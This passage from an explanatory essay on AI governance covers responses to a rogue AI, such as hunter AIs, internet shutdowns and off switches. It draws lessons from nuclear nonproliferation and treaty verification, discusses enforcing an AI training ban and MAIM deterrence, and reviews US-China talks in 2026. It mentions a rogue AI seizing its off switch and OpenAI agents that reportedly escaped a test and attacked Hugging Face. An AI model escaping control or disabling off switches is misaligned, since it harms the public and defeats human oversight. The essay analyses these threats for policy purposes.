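Any of these would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and much of industry. They would contain the AI but not eliminate it, so defenders would still have to find and remove the remaining copies without the internet.

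Vermeer describes two kinds of AI for fighting a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue system. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue system's copies. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, and they would do less damage to infrastructure, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

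The hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, which would be a big advantage over a rogue AI that had to find its own computing power. But the hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI to defeat it, and then people could lose control of the hunter too. Restrictions that kept it under control might also make it too weak to win. Similarly, an off switch would let people remove the vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

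Vermeer suggests that these options might work better in combination. Defenders could use the hunters first, then shut down the internet to keep any surviving copies from spreading, and use the electromagnetic pulse only if everything else failed. He warns that even this might not be enough, and concludes that preventing such a crisis is the top priority.

That conclusion applies to a system that has already spread or is about to. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, which are most likely to work while a system is still small. He also thinks governments that planned together beforehand could respond quickly at the local and national level, with less damage than one country acting alone. This is a reason to agree in advance on who may order a shutdown. That authority could be a limited emergency power instead of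 permanent control over AI.

Vermeer listed ways to prevent a crisis but didn't compare them, either. They include MIRI's proposal to shut down frontier AI, but also alignment research and the use of AI to supervise other AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights and a stronger safety culture among developers. Governments could require both without deciding who may build AI, though neither would stop a developer that ignored the rules or operated beyond those governments' reach.

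## What nuclear nonproliferation shows

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time and there are nine today, and governments have not had to watch whole populations to keep the number that low. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that nuclear models dominate proposals for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

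### The record

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament.

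India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Together the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Several countries have given up nuclear weapons or stopped trying to build them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Sweden and Brazil, among others, abandoned their programmes before producing a bomb. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the institutions around it with averting a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. That claim is hard to prove because other factors also held the number down.

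### Counting the material

The IAEA mainly tracks nuclear material because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to produce. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how this works. Mauricio Baker did this research mostly as a contractor for OpenAI and later led the study of six layers of AI verification.

Each state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of what they hold. Inspectors then check whether the accounts balance:

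material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA tries to notice any loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of how much someone would need to make one weapon:

- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium

Critics say a skilled bomb-maker could manage with between a half and an eighth as much.

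Suppose a store has 1,000 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A government that wanted 8 kg could empty four cans, which inspectors would discover by quickly weighing every can. It could instead take 80 grams from each of 100 cans. To catch this, inspectors could precisely measure a random sample. A sample of 22 cans would have a 90% chance of including at least one that was short. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the cans.

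Accounting for nuclear material is harder in a plant where it flows through pipes. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, 80 kg, enough for ten weapons, could go missing without showing up in the accounts. Inspectors therefore also check the plant's design and watch how people operate it.

The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. That is about two cents for each person in the world, compared with the $140 a year that Bostrom imagined for his freedom tag. The two cents don't include spending by the intelligence agencies that the IAEA also relies on.

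Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead.

### What Iraq hid

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to making a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. The standard inspection agreement covered only facilities that a state declared. Its negotiators had assumed intelligence agencies would find and report any undeclared ones, and that most states couldn't build a complete nuclear supply chain alone. They also thought governments would refuse to give inspectors unrestricted access.

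The IAEA responded by adopting the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must report more of their activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location, though a state that can't provide access may offer an alternative. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces at the sites they visit to collect particles of nuclear material, which enrichment tends to scatter.

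Each state has to ratify the protocol, and many haven't. Even where it applies, inspectors may take a long time to reach a conclusion. In 2021 they were still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements.

Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger rules, but they have rarely been tested. The only known case of a state pursuing a weapons programme under them is Iran, which denies wanting a bomb. Samples from three Iranian sites contained uranium particles that the government struggled to explain.

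Inspectors have rarely found secret nuclear facilities unaided. Baker counts four countries where they investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and Iraq had to admit inspectors after losing a war. Nuclear safeguards therefore involve some surveillance of people, including spying, monitoring of trade and interviews with nuclear staff. But the agencies can concentrate on weapons programmes and their suppliers because nobody can make bomb material at home, which would not be true in Bostrom's hypothetical world of "easy nukes".

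### What the failures got around

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully but was outside the NPT, and the IAEA didn't inspect the reactor. Exporting countries then began coordinating their restrictions on nuclear sales.

Pakistan got around those restrictions. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to a European enrichment company, and took home centrifuge designs and information about suppliers. Pakistan bought many of the parts individually from foreign companies, and tested its first weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

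Stealing centrifuge designs is the closest nuclear equivalent to stealing an AI model's weights, but a design is much less useful than a finished model. Libya had designs and many centrifuge parts, yet it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Someone who steals a model can run it as soon as they have suitable chips.

North Korea, unlike India and Pakistan, had joined the treaty. In 1992 inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Other governments tried for years to stop the programme through diplomacy, but could not make North Korea comply. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

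Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons after promising under the treaty not to.

| Country | What inspectors missed or found | What ended the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Missed secret facilities | The 1991 war |
| Syria | Missed a secret reactor | Israel bombed it |
| Libya | Missed secret facilities | Negotiations with the United States and Britain |
| South Korea | Missed foreign purchases | American pressure |
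| Yugoslavia | Missed secret research | Its own government cancelled it |
| Iran | Missed secret facilities, later found traces of undeclared work | Still in dispute |
| North Korea | Found undeclared plutonium | Nothing; it left the treaty and built a bomb |

Only one of the seven got a bomb, but inspections alone didn't stop any of the others. Inspections may have deterred countries that never tried, but those countries wouldn't appear in a list of attempts.

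### Other reasons for the small number

Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons relied on a powerful ally's protection instead. Japan and West Germany relied on the United States, and South Korea risked losing American protection if it continued its weapons programme. Such guarantees still matter. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that France announced wider nuclear cooperation with eight European partners less than two months before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference.

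A weapons programme takes years and can bring sanctions, which also discouraged governments. So did public revulsion at nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945.

Nobody can measure how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because the governments most willing to sign were often those least interested in a bomb. The treaty probably helped some of them trust their neighbours. Argentina and Brazil, for example, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities and later joined the NPT.

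These other causes would do less to support an AI treaty. An ally might agree to use American or Chinese models instead of training its own, but training a model with any given capability is getting cheaper. Companies also earn money and prestige from building powerful AI, so there is no comparable norm against it. If alliances, cost and norms are the main reasons so few states have nuclear weapons, AI inspectors would have to achieve more than the IAEA has.

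### The attempt at international ownership

Governments first considered a much more centralized system. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with uranium mines. The officials and scientists behind an earlier version thought inspecting rival national programmes would fail, because inspectors would have to judge what each plant was for. If only the authority could operate such plants, any other plant would be a violation regardless of its purpose.

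Baruch added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

MIRI's draft AI treaty keeps the idea of making possession itself the violation, so an unregistered cluster above the size limit is illegal whatever its owner uses it for. But the draft leaves chips under national control and lets the United States and China check on each other, which is closer to what governments eventually accepted for nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI, which would be more like Baruch's plan. The leading country would again have to decide when to give up its lead.

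### Inspections between enemies

The first American and Soviet treaties limiting nuclear arms, signed in 1972, relied on satellites to check compliance because the Soviet Union thought inspectors would be spies. A 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles introduced inspections, and the 1991 START treaty extended them to long-range weapons. Each side told the other where its missiles were and accepted a fixed number of inspections a year.

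Some arrangements were very intrusive. Teams of 30 monitors lived beside certain missile factories and checked any outgoing shipment large enough to hold a banned missile. Under New START, signed in 2010, the inspected country opened the front of a missile but kept the warheads under a soft cover, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. These treaties required almost no surveillance of the public.

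Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for AI. They are good evidence that hostile governments can let each other's inspectors into their most secret sites, but weaker evidence that inspectors would catch an AI violation in time. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of developing a missile banned by the 1987 INF Treaty. Several years after that, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of these missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union had before the treaty. Each side also had thousands of nuclear weapons, so the delay didn't give Russia a decisive advantage. If one secret training run could produce a catastrophic AI, a five-year delay would be far too long.

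The inspections also depended on political relations. They stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### The NPT in 2026

Three months later, the NPT's members ended their review conference without agreement for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on language saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected this and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the final draft forward.

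Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that NPT review conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes, since one has blocked agreement each time. But Wan (2026) argues in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that the dispute over Iran obscured wider problems with the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) provides good evidence for Wan's view. States also argued about North Korea and Ukraine, and Russia, China and Iran blocked even a procedural agreement on strengthening the review process. The divisions remained six months after the conference, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026* (Khotcholava, 2026).

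The treaty remains in force, and its inspections don't depend on a final document. But Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026) reports that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime" and that the next review is not until 2031. An AI treaty would need a faster way to change its rules. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell tenfold a year, it would fall 100,000-fold between two conferences five years apart.

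### Chips and fissile material

Baker argues that AI inspectors could track chips much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. The comparison is closest for large training runs.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, from a more concentrated supply chain |
| How inspectors can detect it | Radiation and stray particles | Chips emit neither, but large sites use a lot of power |
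| What someone can copy | Designs, but not material | Weights, but not chips |
| Who develops it | Governments build weapons; companies run many power plants | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | Electricity, usually from fuel unsuitable for weapons | Wide use across the economy, sometimes from the same model that could do harm |
| Speed of change | The material needed for a bomb changes little | The compute needed for a capability falls quickly |
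| Visibility of a test | Sensors abroad can detect an explosion | A model can be tested without any signal outside the building |

AI inspectors have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because the chip supply chain is narrow, whereas many countries mine uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an "NPT for AI chips", modeled partly on the NPT's restrictions on exporting nuclear material to countries without safeguards.

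But Ansari points out that smuggled chips don't emit radiation that border guards could detect. Inspectors would also have no equivalent of wiping a wall for uranium particles, so they would depend even more than the IAEA does on intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

AI development also has no equivalent of a visible nuclear test. An international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Although a country can build a bomb without testing it, as South Africa did, a test gives other governments evidence that is hard to dispute. Governments negotiated nuclear inspections after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis showed them the danger. The AI incidents of 2026 were much less destructive, and people still disagree about what they imply.

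### Training and inference

Baker concludes that governments could verify rules on large training runs about as well as they have verified nuclear agreements, if they prepare. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments would also have to set up an inspection system early, while it is still incomplete, and keep it flexible enough to strengthen later.

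He roughly estimates that inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year, compared with about 140,000 items in the IAEA's yearly inventories. The estimate assumes that there are 2.5 billion chips worldwide and that a violation would take at least 10,000 of them running for a year. Inspectors would also need other methods to find undeclared chips, since random checks at known sites would miss a hidden data centre just as they missed Iraq's secret buildings.

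The nuclear record therefore supports controlling training while it still needs thousands of chips. It also suggests acting before a crisis. Governments took six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme to adopt the Additional Protocol, and ratification took longer. They had time to learn from their mistake because Iraq had not yet built a bomb, but a secret AI project might finish before anyone discovered it.

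Accounting can reveal that someone has removed plutonium from a store, because less remains than the records list. This doesn't work for inference, since copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors find nothing missing.

AI disarmament would be harder to check for the same reason. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare its production records with the uranium it still had, but no similar comparison could show that a developer had deleted every copy of a model.

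Governments could never be sure they had recovered every copy of Khan's designs either, but they could still try to stop buyers from getting the parts and material. Similar controls could work for a dangerous model that is already public only if using it for harm required something scarce, such as a large data centre or specialized laboratory equipment.

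## Enforcing a ban on states that refuse it

A worldwide ban on dangerous AI is only as effective as its enforcement against the least willing state that could break it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

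A holdout state is one that refuses to join or obey the ban. Inspectors and spies may expose its project, but exposure doesn't stop the project. After inspectors found North Korea's undeclared plutonium, the country eventually left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb.

### Five kinds of pressure

Other governments could respond to a holdout in five ways, listed here from the least forceful to the most.

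| Means | What it requires | Where it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducements | Something the state wants, such as a security guarantee or access to approved AI | Allies and poorer states | A state that expects AI to make it dominant may want that more |
| Denial of chips | Control of the few suppliers, and action against smuggling | States that can't make advanced chips | It doesn't remove chips the state already has |
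| Sanctions | Cooperation from the state's main trading partners | States that depend on trade | They take a long time to work |
| Cyber sabotage | Access to the project's computers or staff | States with poorly secured projects | The victim can repair the damage and improve its security |
| Strikes on data centres | Known locations and a willingness to risk war | States that can't retaliate severely | Copies of the weights and algorithms survive elsewhere |

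The United States already denies China some chips, though it does so to stay ahead rather than to enforce a ban. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in November 2026 the United States also tightened controls on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, and he thinks China is probably many years behind. Denying chips can therefore only delay a country that can build its own chip industry. It could hold back most other countries as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips.

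Sanctions may be too slow. North Korea carried out five of its six nuclear tests after the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on it. A state that refused an AI ban might need much less time than North Korea did. At the speeds assumed earlier, a state that left the ban with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and one a hundred times larger in about a month.

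Scher and colleagues recognize this problem, which arms-control experts call a short breakout time. If governments dismantled the world's AI chips and chip factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild enough of them to break out, but people would lose the AI services they already use. The draft treaty therefore lets the chips keep running. If a state with many chips breaks out, other governments will have little time for anything except sabotage or a strike.

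### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states may deter one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect no major power to let a rival build an AI strong enough to dominate everyone else, since the rival might use it against them or lose control of it. Each would threaten to sabotage such a project, so none would have much to gain from starting one.

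They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could still retaliate and destroy the other after a first strike. Under MAIM, a state would first spy on a rival's project. It could then covertly sabotage the project, for instance by having an insider corrupt the training data. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling system or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre.

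MAIM depends on four conditions:

- States must be able to see what their rivals' projects are doing.
- The projects must be vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they will be, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could attack it during construction.
- The threats must be credible, so each state needs the means to carry them out and a reputation for being willing to.
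- Everyone must know which projects would provoke an attack and how each side would escalate. Otherwise a state might attack a data centre that only serves ordinary customers.

The first condition may be the hardest to meet. From outside, a data centre training a commercial model looks much like one training a superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states could miss a decisive advance, or launch an attack because of a false alarm. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in an essay that deterrence can work without perfect visibility, partly because AI companies are easy to spy on. That may be true now, but if companies protect their models better against theft, rival states will also find it harder to spy on them. Barnett and Scher add that large training runs may be relatively easy to sabotage, but that nobody knows whether a state could keep sabotaging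 them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be some who don't. It also predicts that the regime will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to carry out. But it doesn't reject deterrence. A race would also increase the risk of war, and slowing AI down would give researchers more time to make it safe.

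MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in what triggers the response. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a state would attack a project that had not yet harmed anyone, perhaps on evidence that only its spies had seen. The targeted state might sincerely believe that the attack was unprovoked.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang respond to the charge that they are promoting war by saying they are not calling for attacks on other countries' AI projects. They say states already have the means and motives to threaten such projects, and that careful management could make the situation more stable. This is a fair answer to the charge, but it doesn't show that the deterrence would work.

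Even a stable system of sabotage threats would miss some rogue AI. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a routine test rather than an attempt to dominate the world. OpenAI itself had missed the warning signs, so a foreign government would have had little reason to threaten sabotage beforehand.

### Enforcement under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has a broader purpose than MAIM. Its training limit would apply to everyone, whether or not they wanted to dominate others.

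| | MAIM | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What is off limits | Projects that threaten other powers | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research |
| Who judges a violation | Each state for itself | Member states, through shared institutions and their own intelligence |
| First response | Spying and covert sabotage | Diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans |
| Last resort | Strikes on data centres, then wider conflict | Whatever means members have to disrupt the project |
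| States with few chips | Mostly outside the bargain, apart from controls on chip sales | Under pressure to join, with no access to new AI chips if they refuse |

The draft treaty would encourage its members to help detect dangerous projects in countries outside the agreement, but would not require them to. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by two very worried superpowers could bring in nearly every other country, or suppress AI development in those that stayed out. They admit it is hard to predict how well enforcement would work. Leaders might conclude that a secret project was about to succeed, and abandon the treaty to build superintelligence first.

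One clear advantage of a treaty over MAIM is that everyone would know the limit in advance. A state could not easily claim to have misunderstood a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. States could also combine the two approaches, using the treaty's inspections to decide whether sabotage was justified. But a government that expects attacks may refuse the inspections, as Iran has.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

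On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq then began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack made an Iraqi bomb more likely in the long run. She found that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq's earlier efforts had lacked direction. The attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit money and people to a determined effort. Defenders of the attack can reply that he already wanted a bomb and that losing the reactor closed off one way to get it. Nobody can know what he would have done with a working reactor, but the programme ended only after a war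 and years of intrusive inspections.

Syria is a better example for advocates of strikes. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a secret reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. Syria didn't retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt it. Israel didn't publicly admit the attack until 2018, which may have made it easier for the Syrian government to avoid a war. The programme also depended heavily on one building and on foreign expertise, and a civil war began less than four years later.

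Experts generally attribute Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed there, but its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm also spread to computers far beyond the plant. Covert sabotage can cause real damage without starting a war, but one successful attack may delay a program by only months.

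In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all its enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had only just declared that plant. Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (2026) notes that the bombing began the day inspectors were due to visit it. Inspectors still haven't seen it. The United States and Israel attacked again when a new war began on 28 February 2026.

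The strikes did lasting physical damage. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But inspectors can no longer account for 440.9 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they visited Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025 and have had no access to the bombed sites since. Iran had enriched the uranium to 60%. By the IAEA's measure, it contains enough uranium-235 for about ten weapons, although Iran would probably enrich it further before using it.

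In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. Iran says it won't let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's conditions. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Both of their bombing campaigns followed critical findings by the IAEA.

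This accusation matters for an AI treaty whether or not it is fair. The MIRI draft would require every member to declare its large chip clusters. If governments expected others to use these declarations as a list of targets, they would have a strong reason to omit some clusters.

A large data centre is easier to find than hidden uranium, and destroying it could stop training for years if other countries refuse to sell replacement chips. In this respect, strikes might work better against AI than against a nuclear programme. But they would work worse in that a developer can copy a half-trained model to another site in advance and resume training there, while Iran couldn't copy its enriched uranium. So a strike is most useful against a state that has few large sites and can't replace its chips.

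### A holdout with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries attacked them. Even in 1994, before North Korea had tested a bomb, the United States considered striking its reactor but held back, partly because it feared a war that could devastate South Korea. A state that refused a ban and could destroy its attackers' cities would be much harder to threaten.

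Attacking a nuclear power doesn't always cause a nuclear war. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed several nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia and didn't threaten the survival of the Russian state. A government that saw AI as the key to its future power might consider an attack on its data centres a much greater threat.

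A strike on a holdout reduces the overall danger only if

e × r > w × h

Here r is the chance that the holdout's project will cause a catastrophe, and e is the share of that risk a strike would remove. w is the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, and h is how bad that war would be compared with the AI catastrophe. The table sets h at one half, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Risk from the project (r) | Share removed (e) | Chance of nuclear war (w) | Risk removed | Risk added (w × h) | Does the strike reduce the danger? |
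|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half | 5% | 5 points | 2.5 points | Yes |
| 10% | Half | 20% | 5 points | 10 points | No |
| 50% | Half | 20% | 25 points | 10 points | Yes |
| 50% | A tenth | 20% | 5 points | 10 points | No |

The last row covers a strike that only delays the project. If a coalition had to repeat its attacks, the cumulative risk of nuclear war would grow. Ten confrontations with a 5% chance each would carry a 40% chance overall.

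A threat that works does much less harm than a strike. If the coalition had to carry out only one threat in ten, the chance of war would fall from 20% to 2%. But the holdout has to believe the threat. In the second row, the coalition would expect to be worse off if it carried out the threat, and the holdout could guess this.

Fear can make a threat more credible. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the ban. The figures support him, since a coalition that puts the risk from the project at 50% has a good reason to act, while one that puts it at 10% doesn't. But the holdout's leaders may put the risk at 1%. They would then see the ban as an attempt to keep their country weak and might doubt that the coalition believed its own warnings, which could lead to a war that neither side wanted.

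Enforcing a ban wouldn't require bombing most nuclear-armed states. North Korea, for example, has nuclear weapons but can't make advanced AI chips, so other governments could try to stop it from getting chips. This would become less effective as the compute needed for a dangerous model fell. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few holdouts, as long as they don't already have too many untracked chips.

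The United States and China have nuclear weapons, large numbers of chips and the leading AI companies, and no coalition could safely force either of them to obey a ban. A ban therefore depends on both agreeing to it, and force could at most help them deal with weaker states.

### Whether frightened states would comply

Advocates of a ban reply that force would rarely be necessary. A superintelligence that escaped would threaten every country, including the one that built it, so a government that understood this would not want to build one. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the danger, and think even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them.

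A government can own nuclear weapons without much fear that they will turn on it, but it might fear this of a superintelligence. That fear would remove the main reason to cheat on a ban, but only for governments that fear their own AI. A government might believe that its scientists could control a superintelligence and that its rival's could not. It would then want to build one first, even if it feared AI as much as other governments did.

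Even a government that feared its own AI might keep building it if it expected others to cheat on a ban. Suppose its leaders see a 10% chance of catastrophe if they build superintelligence and a 30% chance if they leave it to a more reckless rival. They would stop if the rival did, but not otherwise. Shared fear can make them want an agreement, but they also need inspections good enough to show that the rival is keeping it.

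During the Cold War, fear led the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their nuclear weapons and accept inspections, but neither gave the weapons up. This suggests that fear alone can persuade states to accept limits but may not persuade them to accept a ban. Partial limits may be less useful for AI if one forbidden training run could cause a catastrophe.

### US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to share some of this fear. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, but the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as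 a trap. Later that year, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

Talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. In May the US and Chinese presidents agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent said one aim was to keep such models away from "non-state actors". This is easier than restraining each other, because neither government wants terrorists to have these models.

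In September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and they would need to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

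Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China had established a new AI dialogue and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Nine days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

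By late November, neither country had agreed to limit its training runs or let the other inspect its data centres. The incident channel could still make a war less likely. If a rogue AI attacked Chinese computers from American servers, a quick and believable warning might stop China from treating it as an attack by the United States. The channel would be less useful if one government were secretly sabotaging the other's AI projects, because that government would have a reason to lie about the cause of an incident.
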